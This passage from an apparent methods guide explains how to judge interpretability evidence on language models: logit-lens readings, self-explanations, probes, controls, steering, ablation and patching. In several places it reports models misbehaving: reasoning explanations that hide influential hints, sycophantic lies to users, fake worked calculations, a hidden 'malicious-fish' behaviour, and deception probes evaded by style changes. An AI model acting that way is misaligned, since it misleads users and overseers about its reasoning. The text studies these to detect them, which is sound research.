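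The post is better evidence than a transcript because it rules out the possibility that the model simply confused a seahorse with a fish from the start. But the logit lens reads activations without changing them, so its results are associations. They support only a narrow claim, that in one Llama model, on the tested prompts, intermediate layers favour tokens related to "sea horse" and "emoji" before the last layers produce a different emoji. The Llama readings don't establish that the same thing happens in ChatGPT, which is a closed model. They also concern the first wrong emoji more than the long run of corrections. Imitation of self-correcting text remains a good explanation for those corrections, and it is compatible with the post's account of the first error.

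Vogel left open why models answer yes. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes the post's two suggestions. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the training text may contain their mistake. Or models and people may both generalise from the other sea creatures that have emoji. A seahorse emoji was formally proposed but rejected in 2018. Meta has not released Llama's training text, so outsiders can't count how often the mistake occurs in it. Vogel also conjectured that reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own outputs, helps models learn which tokens they can actually produce.

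Nobody appears to have published a test of the account since, and later pages mostly retell it. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* gives the same explanation and credits it to Brian Huang, and Spicker works through Vogel's analysis on a personal blog. Because these pages share one analysis, they count as one piece of evidence. A researcher could test the account without much difficulty on an open-weight model by adding a row for a seahorse emoji to the unembedding matrix. The row would be built from the way the rows of other animal emoji relate to the words for those animals. If Vogel is right, the model should choose the new token without further training, and a token whose row was built for an unrelated animal should score lower.

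The lens has its own weaknesses, which matter for any post that relies on it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports a near-zero probability for the forbidden word in the first 22 of 28 layers and comments that the model has not yet "decided" on a token. That may be true, but early layers may also hold the information in a form that the final step can't read. A later method, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer and gets sensible readings from much earlier layers in some models. A near-zero probability in an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent.

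*J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post about a newer lens, found that a lens could also score well just by predicting commas, spaces and other frequent tokens. Its authors admit they made this mistake.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a positive control to test a blank reading. The researchers looked for traces of a hidden behaviour, "malicious-fish", in a model's activations on neutral prompts, and the lens found no related words. They then applied the lens to activations that had to contain the behaviour by construction, and words about poison and fish took 10 of the top 100 places at layer 32. This showed that the lens could detect the behaviour when it was present, so the blank result was some evidence of its absence. They also searched for Chinese, Japanese and German equivalents, because words in those languages dominated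 the lists and an English-only search could have missed most of the signal.

### When a model explains its own answer

Spicker treats the seahorse failure as a gap in self-knowledge, because the model has information about seahorses but not about its own output vocabulary. People still often ask models how they work and post the replies as evidence. Model self-descriptions, meaning a model's statements about its own states or workings, need separate treatment from transcripts like the seahorse ones, which are informative because they show what the model did. A self-description is informative about the model's internals only if it is true, and the text alone can't establish that.

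In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a comparison of a model's explanation of its arithmetic with the computation they traced inside it. They followed which features influenced which others as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other handled only the last digits, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes results ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They also traced how Claude computed the sum in that conversation and found the same parallel routes.

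Emanuel Ameisen, an Anthropic research engineer, explains why in IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. Claude learned the textbook description from its training data but developed its method of calculation independently during training, so the two need not agree.

The description comes from a single transcript, but one is enough to show that a fluent, plausible self-description can be wrong. The trace is the weaker evidence of the two. It is Anthropic's own finding about a closed model, and Anthropic has since pointed out that the tracing method leaves out the computations inside attention heads, where a carrying step could in principle be hidden.

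Work on an open-weight model makes the general picture more credible. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama 3.1 8B adds using numbers placed on circles, like hours on a clock face, and handles months the same way. In *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin repeated the analysis with new code and found the same six circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. The circle of 10, for example, represents the last digit. These results don't confirm the trace of Claude, but they make it less surprising, because a second model also adds without the schoolbook method.

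Stated reasons are sometimes right. In the same set of case studies, Claude wrote out the steps for the square root of 0.64, and the trace matched them. When given a cosine it couldn't compute, it worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested and presented the result as a calculation. Both texts looked like ordinary working. Three or four hand-picked examples can't show which kind is more common, so other researchers have tried to measure how often each occurs.

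The *faithfulness* of an explanation is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. In one common test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C", and keeps the cases where the model switches to C. The hint made the difference in those cases, so a faithful explanation should mention it. If 100 answers switch and 30 of their explanations mention the hint, the faithfulness rate is 30%.

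*Lie to Me* (2026) applied this kind of test to a range of open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Earlier work had found that closed models had low rates of acknowledging the hints that influenced their answers. The open-weight models also left out influential hints, and their acknowledgment rates differed systematically between model families. *Lie to Me* predicted the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or grading code, but models were less likely to acknowledge social pressure, such as an appeal to authority. The paper suggests that admitting deference conflicts with training for independent reasoning, but the test can't confirm this further hypothesis about internals. The measured rates may also be somewhat too low, because an automatic classifier can miss indirect acknowledgments.

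*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a different test. One model answers a question and explains its answer. Other models then predict how the first will answer a similar question, once with the explanation and once without. If they are right 70 times out of 100 without it and 80 times with it, the explanation has fixed 10 of 30 errors, a normalised gain of a third. Across the models tested, this gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations improved with size among the six Qwen 3 models, but closed models showed no clear trend.

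The two results can both be right. An explanation can help with prediction by naming the considerations that usually decide such questions, but omit the hint that decided this one. It can also predict behaviour without describing the computation. For example, "I add numbers correctly" would predict Claude's sums very well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that conclusions vary across tasks and models. Readers should therefore ask which test produced a given faithfulness rate.

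The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) takes a harder line on self-explanations, calling them "questionably faithful" and arguing that existing tests don't suit them. One reason it gives is that asking for an explanation can change the answer being explained. Another is that models may give misleading rationales because they hallucinate or tend to agree with the user. Its most basic reason is that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. Researchers can test this last claim empirically. If it were true without exception, a self-description could be right only by luck or by the kind of inference an outside observer could make.

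### When a self-description gains weight

To test a model's description of its own internal state, the experimenter has to know the right answer in advance. That is possible when the experimenter sets the state, as in concept injection, where researchers add the direction of a known concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. They choose the concept at random and keep it out of the prompt. If the model's reports then follow the concept from one trial to the next, the reports have some connection to its internals. They become evidence about states of that kind in that model, but the result doesn't show that the model reports reliably on its arithmetic or its feelings.

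Trials without an injection are essential. If a model reports an injected thought in 40 of 50 trials with an injection and in 38 of 50 without one, its reports are little evidence that it can detect injections. Some interventions make a model more inclined to say yes to any question, so it also helps to ask a few unrelated questions whose correct answer is no.

An intervention can also produce an accurate report by a path that does not run through the state being reported. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing, and *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, draws on their work. Suppose researchers inject the concept "bread". This may make the word "bread" more likely in any reply, including a reply to "What are you thinking about?". The answer would be correct even if the model could not detect the change. The post therefore favours a strict criterion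 that requires the model both to report that something is unusual and to identify the concept.

The same reasoning applies to denials. Many chatbots answer questions about their feelings with a fixed sentence, whatever the conversation was about. *The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”*, an unreviewed post, reports that the activations of open-weight models still differ between good and bad news while the models produce that sentence. Those differences needn't amount to feelings, but a reply that stays the same whatever happens inside the model is no evidence about its internal states, whether it denies or affirms them.

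## Judging probing results on open-weight models

Researchers often train a probe on a model's activations instead of studying its replies. With an open-weight model, this takes one graphics card and perhaps an afternoon, which helps explain why so many probing results appear on forums and preprint servers. A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned, but a reader can check for most of these reasons.

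### How a linear probe works

The invented truth probe from earlier will serve as the example. The team runs its 4,000 labelled statements through the model and saves the activations h at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. On 3,000 of the statements, it then fits

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. The list w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −1) and b = 0.2, the weighted sum is 1, adding b gives 1.2, and p is about 0.77, so the probe labels the statement true. Training adjusts w and b until p is as high as possible for the true statements and as low as possible for the false ones. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

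The team then tests the probe on the other 1,000 statements, because high accuracy on the training statements would show little. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and a linear probe with one weight for each can usually fit 3,000 labels perfectly even if they were assigned by coin toss.

Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, a perfect one gets 1, and one that ranks the statements backwards gets less than 0.5. For numerical properties, such as a city's latitude, the usual score is R², the share of the property's variation that the probe's predictions explain.

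A high score on held-out data shows that the probe can read the property from this layer, for inputs like those in the test. The network computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. A probe's score is therefore better evidence of how easily a property can be read out than of whether the information is there at all.

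A probe's score also does not prove that the model uses the property. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can extract properties that a network inherits from its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer) but does not use.

### What a classifier can do without the activations

The easiest check is to compare the probe's accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. A report that doesn't give the class proportions has not passed this check. Suppose a probe gets 92% on 1,000 test items, of which 900 belong to one class. Always guessing that class would score 90%, so the probe gets only 20 more items right. It might do so by labelling 40 of the 100 rare items correctly and 20 of the common ones incorrectly, and so miss 60% of the cases that the researchers probably cared about. Its accuracy would then be 97.8% on the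 common class and 40% on the rare one, an average of about 69%. On a test set of only 100 items, the difference between 92% and 90% could easily be due to chance.

A harder baseline is a classifier trained on the input text alone, with no network involved. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built such baselines for four well-known sets of probing results. For text, the classifiers mostly used counts of short runs of letters or words. Garg calls the baseline's score the floor and the best possible score the ceiling, and measures how much of the gap between them the probe recovers:

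$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

If a text-only classifier got 85% on the invented truth task and the ceiling was 100%, the probe's 91% would recover 6 of 15 points, or 40%. Some of the published probes do much better than this and some much worse:

| What the probe predicts | Input-only baseline | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 for Llama 2 7B, 0.36 for Llama 2 70B |
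| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education or social status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The Othello network learned the board game from lists of moves. The linear probe for black and white did worse than a baseline that used only which player placed each disc and ignored later flips, so this probe is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The probe for "mine" and "theirs", however, is good evidence that it does.

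The strength of the truth results depends on how the researchers tested the probes. When they trained and tested on number comparisons, the text-only classifier reached 0.97 to 0.99, because the wording of the numbers mostly determines the answer. For example, a statement that something is larger than ninety-eight is likely to be false. Wording doesn't give away the answer for Spanish vocabulary, so the 0.97 after transfer is much stronger evidence than the same score on number comparisons. For the user-attribute probes, language models generated the conversations by playing users whose words would reveal the attribute. A text classifier could therefore do nearly everything the probe did, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model represents its users.

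Garg is an independent researcher, and the paper is a preprint. A better text classifier would raise some of the floors. But the comparisons need only the inputs, labels and data splits that the original researchers released, so a reader could repeat most of them on a laptop.

### Control tasks

A probe may also do the work itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then made a control task by drawing a random label for each word in the vocabulary and using it wherever that word occurred. "Bank" might count as an adverb in every sentence. No fact about English makes it one, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

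$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A report of 95% on the task and 90% on the control resembles the second row. Its selectivity is 5 points, so the 95% can't show whether the activations hold the property in an accessible form or only identify the words, which the probe then learns to map to labels. It doesn't show that the property is missing either, since the table's three results come from different probes on the same activations. The sensible next step is to try a simpler probe. If a linear one still gets 95% while its control score drops to 70%, the finding is much better supported.

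Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer. If someone claims that a property "lives in layer 15" because probe accuracy is highest there, the accuracy may be high for the same reason.

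The random labels must follow some pattern that the probe could exploit. If the truth team gave each statement its own random label, nothing the probe memorised from 3,000 statements would help with 1,000 new ones, and the control score would be about 50% however flexible the probe. The team should instead draw one random label for each city and element, so that every statement about Canberra, for example, is labelled true. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this principle to probes that predict which states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them in. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.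 All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, which position can't explain. The mean AUROC difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Some researchers doubt that the control score measures only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one. By the usual measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper suggests that the activations themselves may help with arbitrary labels, because they contain the identity of each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a complicated probe counts against the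 result. This avoids some of the hand-tuning that selectivity requires. Few forum posts will include this measure, but a linear probe with a well-designed control task is usually enough to catch the worst cases.

### The dead salmon test

A random-network control keeps the labels and the type of probe but replaces the network with an untrained copy that has the same architecture and random parameters. Anything a probe finds in this copy must come from the input, the architecture or the method.

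*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after the scans of a dead salmon mentioned earlier. Neuroscientists showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Méloux and colleagues treat an untrained network as the equivalent of the fish. If a method finds sentiment or grammar in an untrained network, the same finding in a trained network needs more support.

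They tested this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 1,000 sentences, and repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with fresh random parameters. They then calculated

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{random networks that score at least as well as the trained one}}{1+\text{all random networks}}$$

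If 3 of 100 random networks did at least as well as the trained one, the p-value would be 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.01 with 100 random networks, and 1/21, just below the customary 0.05, with 20.

The probe on trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but it was not significantly better than the probes on random networks at any layer, though its advantage over them tended to grow in the later layers. Probes on random networks can do well because even a random network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different lists of numbers. A probe can learn which lists go with good reviews, and it then works much like a word count. In a second test, on parts of speech, only the middle layers of trained BERT did significantly better than the random networks. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical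 information, since much of it is already available from the embeddings.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that the activations of Llama 2 models contain the coordinates of named places. Méloux and colleagues also repeated part of this study on Pythia-160M, a far smaller open-weight model. A probe on the embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached an R² of about 0.45. When the embeddings passed through randomised layers, this fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network their lead was about 25 standard deviations.

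So the place result held up, but most of the R² was there without any trained layers. The gap of 25 standard deviations rules out chance but doesn't show that the improvement is large, because the random networks' scores vary so little that even a small improvement produces a gap like that. Gurnee and Tegmark do not appear to have replied in print. Garg's baselines are the closest to an independent check on their larger models, and they support a similar conclusion. The spelling of place names alone gives an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States, and the published probes explain 63 to 77% of the remaining variance. That is a substantial result, but the New York City result has little support.

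Méloux and colleagues conclude more broadly that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like an average from a survey, and state which questions it should answer, which explanations they considered, and how they measure error. For the truth probe, the question is which label goes with given activations, the candidates are all possible values of w and b, and the error is the share of wrong labels. The team should then report its uncertainty, for example by retraining the probe on resampled statements and recording how much w changes. If very different directions label the statements equally well, the team should report the whole set instead of calling one of them "the truth direction".

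In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the field's improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is their reply to the objection that the field needs better methods and not more statistics. They want researchers to run controls and report uncertainty, but they treat their own notation as optional and exempt exploratory work. This seems right for probes, where the extra runs take little compute. They also list other affected methods, including sparse autoencoders, which can produce interpretable-looking features from untrained networks. The ICML conference lists the paper on its 2026 site, but the three probing experiments are in an appendix, which reviewers may not have checked.

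Random controls can fail too. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a control that compares a direction with random directions drawn to match the spread of a model's activations. A few dimensions dominated the activations of the Qwen and Llama models in the study, so nearly all the random directions pointed the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. To beat 95% of random pairs, two directions needed a similarity above 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, but only 0.26 in OLMo 3. No real finding could pass the test in Qwen, so failing it there is not evidence against a finding. Before relying on a random control, a reader should check that the random scores are low enough for a real finding to exceed them.

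### Truth probes on new kinds of lies

Held-out statements from the same list as the training data share its topics, sentence patterns and quirks, so a test set from another source is usually much harder. This matters for truth probes, for example, because people would like to use them as lie detectors, which would have to work on lies that weren't in the training data.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested each probe on every other kind of data. They also built two harder datasets.

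For the first, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an invented user who had impressive qualifications and a stated opinion. If the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, they counted that as a sycophantic lie. For comparison, they used cases where the model kept its answer.

In the second set, the statements followed a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A user who had given this prompt would expect falsehoods, so the researchers counted the *true* statements as lies.

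The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on new data of the kind they were trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement also worked well on the other four. But on both sets of lies, their AUROCs fell to about 0.55, which is hardly better than guessing. The labels in the second set are reversed, so a score of 0.55 there fits neither a probe for literal truth, which should score near 0, nor a probe for what the user expects, which should score near 1. Probes trained on the reversed set scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement, which is worse than chance.

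When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data, it did well everywhere. They conclude that the model has truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that there is no general one. That is a fair point about the model, but it is less useful to someone using a lie detector, because the combined probe had seen examples of every kind of lie in the test. They also caution that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

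Their general direction is also an example of information that a probe can read but the model may not use. They added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the preference slightly, by 0.05 on a logarithmic scale, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

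Narrow training data can cause this kind of failure, and researchers can sometimes repair it. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes for deceptive text on Gemma 3 models had AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks, but changing the writing style reduced the probes on the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to chance. After training on texts in varied styles, probes on the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models reached about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. The activations had therefore contained the information that the first probes missed, but a claim based on those probes would still have been wrong about any text in an unfamiliar style.

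A lower score on new data can also mean that the new data contain less information. Garg tested this with small networks that estimate an effect from several simulated studies, where the floor and ceiling have exact values. On the new data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 78% of the available gap before the change and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 82% after it, so the lower R² is not evidence of a worse representation. Less information in the new data seldom explains a truth probe's lower score, because a statement about a new topic is just as true or false as one about an old topic.

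### The best of 160 probes

Suppose a team trains a probe at each of 32 layers and 5 token positions, which makes 160 probes, and tests them all on 100 items, half of each class. Suppose also that none of them has learned anything. Each probe then gets about 50 items right, give or take 5. A single probe has only a 0.6% chance of getting 63 or more, so someone who saw that score alone might call it highly significant. If the probes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 160 gets there is

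$$1-(1-0.006)^{160}\approx 62\%$$

The best of the 160 will therefore typically score about 63%, and may appear in the paper as a "truth signal at layer 21". In practice, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the probes are not independent and the best score is usually somewhat lower. As with the 32 layers earlier, the remedy is to test the best probe once on new items. If none are left, a stricter threshold helps. To keep the risk of any false alarm among 160 probes below 5%, the best one would need 68 correct answers out of 100. A larger test set helps even more, because with 1,000 items the best of 160 useless probes would score only about 54%.

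The random split of items into training and test sets can also produce a lucky result, so researchers should repeat the analysis with several seeds (the numbers that fix these random choices) and report how much the results vary. A probe that scores 63% with one seed and 52% with the next has probably detected nothing. Fitting a linear probe adds little randomness, but researchers who trained the underlying network themselves should train several networks.

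*Refit the Probe* (2026) has an example of a clean pass. Its control probes were trained on ten shuffled sets of labels across three model seeds. On one task, parity (whether a count is odd or even), the average control scores stayed between 49.8 and 50.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Results on natural language are rarely this clear, but the gap between a probe's score and its controls' scores should still be much larger than the differences between seeds.

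### Confounds

Even a probe that passes every check so far may have learned something that merely accompanies the property in the data, such as familiarity instead of truth in the earlier example. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model with a neuron that becomes active when the model chooses a masculine Spanish word for "the doctor". If all doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, nobody can tell whether the neuron responds to the profession or to the gender. Only a response to the profession would be evidence of bias. More data of the same kind can't settle the question, so the researchers need sentences that separate profession from gender, such as one that says outright that the doctor is a man, or one about a man with another job.

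Truth probes have a similar problem with instructions. If the prompts in the training data always call for a correct answer, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this "perfect aliasing", because training on such data can't determine which of the two a probe tracks. If a later prompt asks for a false answer, the probe may track the prescribed answer, and its score will collapse even though the model still represents the truth. This could partly explain the strange 0.55 on Ying and colleagues' reversed set.

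Topic and length are the most common confounds and the easiest to test. If prompts that ask for a lie are longer than prompts that ask for the truth, a classifier given only the word count will do well, and the researcher should report its score. Matching the lengths and retraining the probe is a better test. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained to detect lies in English also detected them in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, with a perfect average score. This result held up when the study checked for prompt length. Its other headline result, that a probe built on Qwen can detect deception in the Phi-3 and SmolLM2 models, held up less well under the same check. The paper deserves credit for reporting this, but the weaker result should lower a reader's confidence in what it calls a "universal deception geometry". The perfect score also deserves some suspicion, since translated prompts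 may share cues other than deception.

Nobody can rule out every confound, so a reader can ask which two or three other properties the probe could most plausibly be detecting in the data, and whether the researchers tested for them. If the researchers list none, the reader can usually find one by reading twenty of the training examples.

### What open-weight results say about closed models

Outsiders can't run any of these checks on a closed model, so they have to argue from open-weight ones. The strength of the argument depends on why the open-weight result holds. Language models have similar architectures, train on overlapping text and learn to predict the next token. They differ more in post-training, the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. If a result recurs across model families, sizes and training stages, it most likely comes from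 something all these models share, and a closed model probably shares it too. If it appears only in one developer's chat model, it may come from that developer's post-training, and outsiders know little about how another company's post-training differs.

Ying and colleagues' study contains both kinds of evidence. They reproduced their key findings on smaller Llama models and on two sizes of Qwen, so the broad pattern doesn't depend on one developer's models. Linear probes could very likely also separate ordinary true and false statements in a closed model of similar design.

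The results on sycophantic lies are harder to apply to closed models because they depend on post-training. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth (without the ethical statements) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion Llama models. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. The Qwen models showed a similar fall, which is some reason to expect a fall in closed models too, but not a basis for estimating its size. Training a model specifically against sycophancy might well change these activations in some other way.

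Trends across model sizes also need careful interpretation. Under ordinary training, Kumar's probes did worse on larger Gemma models than on smaller ones, but this was because the training data was narrow. With varied styles, the probes worked about equally well at 4 and 27 billion parameters. Anyone who extended the first trend to a much larger closed model would have predicted that probes would fail there.

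Agreement between model families is also weaker evidence than it would be if the families were independent. The developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma use much of the same web text, and some train on the outputs of other companies' models. But if a result comes from that shared text, the overlap strengthens the inference that it also holds in a closed model, which has probably learned from much of the same text.

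At best, only the general finding carries over to other models. The layer, direction and score are specific to one set of parameters, so a developer would have to retrain the probe on its own model. From the evidence above, an outsider could reasonably write that *closed chat models probably also have activations from which a linear probe can separate true from false factual statements*. Only a closed model's developer can test whether such a probe would detect that model flattering its user.

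## Judging experiments that change a model's internals

A developer could retrain the truth probe on its own closed model and still not know whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Testing that requires changing the activations and comparing the outputs. Researchers add a direction to the activations (steering), remove part of them (ablation), or copy some in from another run (activation patching). Any of these can produce a large effect for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so judging such a result mostly means checking what the researchers compared it with.

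### Steering

Steering, like the earlier intervention with the truth probe, adds a direction v to one layer's activations h at a strength α. The later layers then compute from h + αv. The team in the invented truth-probe example uses its probe's weights as v. Other researchers get v by subtracting the average activations on one kind of text from the average on another. Scaling v to length 1 makes values of α comparable between directions.

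Suppose the team steers the model on 200 false statements and counts how often the model calls them true. The rate is 10% without steering and 38% at strength 8, which looks like a large effect. The team then draws 20 random directions of length 1 and adds each at the same strengths. It also gives the steered model an unrelated quiz with four options per question.

| Strength α | Calls false statements true, truth direction | The same, average of 20 random directions | Difference | Quiz accuracy, truth direction |
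|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 72% |
| 4 | 13% | 12% | 1 point | 70% |
| 8 | 38% | 34% | 4 points | 51% |
| 16 | 52% | 50% | 2 points | 26% |

At strength 8, random directions produce 24 of the 28 points. Judging by the quiz results, this is probably because a push of this size damages the model whatever its direction. At strength 16, the model is close to guessing on both tasks. The remaining 4 points may be due to chance. If 6 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the truth direction, the p-value from the dead salmon test would be 7/21, or about 0.33. A rate of 38% with the truth direction, 11% with random ones and an unchanged quiz score would have been good evidence.

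A random direction can also be too weak a control. A layer has thousands of dimensions, and a random direction may lie mostly in those that have little effect on later layers. A stricter control is a direction the team obtained in the same way as v but with different labels, for example by retraining the probe on shuffled labels or on whether a text mentions food. It must have the same length as v.

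The row for strength 0 gives the false positive rate, which is as essential here as in concept injection. A person or another model grading the outputs shouldn't be told which ones came from the steered model.

Real steering results show the same trade-off between effect and damage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark on Gemma 2 models in which every increase in steering strength made the model follow instructions less well, regardless of the method used to find the direction. In a study of image generators, steering against an unwanted concept pushed between 45% and 100% of activations outside their normal size range. A model grading the images found visible flaws in 43 to 61% of the steered images, compared with 1 or 2% of those from the unmodified generators. Readers can miss this trade-off when a report gives results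 for only one steering strength.

Shi and colleagues also discuss a November 2025 update from Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding harmful intent to the questions lowered its accuracy to 48.1%, and steering against a single "refusal" feature raised it to 93%. The effect is large, but the update includes no broad test of other behaviours, so we can't tell whether the feature affects only refusal.

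A steering experiment with good controls shows that adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour in the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the model uses that direction to produce the behaviour when nobody intervenes.

### Ablation

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. The researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with the component's activations removed or overwritten, and checks whether the behaviour persists. The result can depend heavily on what replaces the original activations.

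Suppose a neuron's value is close to 5 on every text, and later layers rely on this constant. Setting the neuron to zero could ruin the model's answer about the river bank, even though the neuron carries no information about rivers. Replacing its value with the average would change almost nothing. A second neuron might have a value of 10 in river sentences and 0 in money sentences. Its average is about 5, a value it never takes, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Using the neuron's value from another text is safer in this case, and researchers call this resample or counterfactual ablation. A fourth method, optimal ablation, trains the replacement value to do as little harm as possible. If two or more of these methods agree, the finding probably doesn't depend on the choice of replacement.

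If ablating a component doesn't change a model's behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the component does nothing. When two attention heads both carry "boat" to the end of the sentence, removing either one may have no effect because the other is enough, so the researcher has to remove both together to see what they do. An ablation that does change behaviour can also mislead, since removing a large enough part of any network will ruin most behaviours. Researchers can check for this by removing the same number of randomly chosen components and by measuring performance on unrelated tasks.

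A 2025 study by Marks and others, described by Shi and colleagues, used the first of these controls well. The researchers trained a classifier to predict people's professions from a model's activations, on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read the labels of 67 features that influenced the classifier in Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model, and ablated the 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Ablating 55 random features left it at 24.4%, so the improvement came from the choice of features. In the larger Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 18.2% to 50.0%. The study did not test whether a single direction fitted to gender would have worked as well.

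### Activation patching

The earlier example of activation patching used the fishermen's sentence and the robbers' sentence. They make a good pair because "bank" is the eighth word of both, so each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Let F again be the model's preference for "mud" over "lobby", and suppose it is 4 on the fishermen's sentence and −3 on the robbers'. A researcher copies one attention head's activations in both directions:

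| Sentence the model reads | Activations copied from | F before | F after | Share of the gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbers | Fishermen | −3 | 2 | 71% |
| Fishermen | Robbers | 4 | 3 | 14% |

The first row is evidence of sufficiency, because this head's activations alone move the model most of the way to "mud". The second row is evidence against necessity, because the model still prefers "mud" without them, so other components must also carry the river meaning. Someone might call this "the river head" after running only the first experiment, or dismiss it after running only the second.

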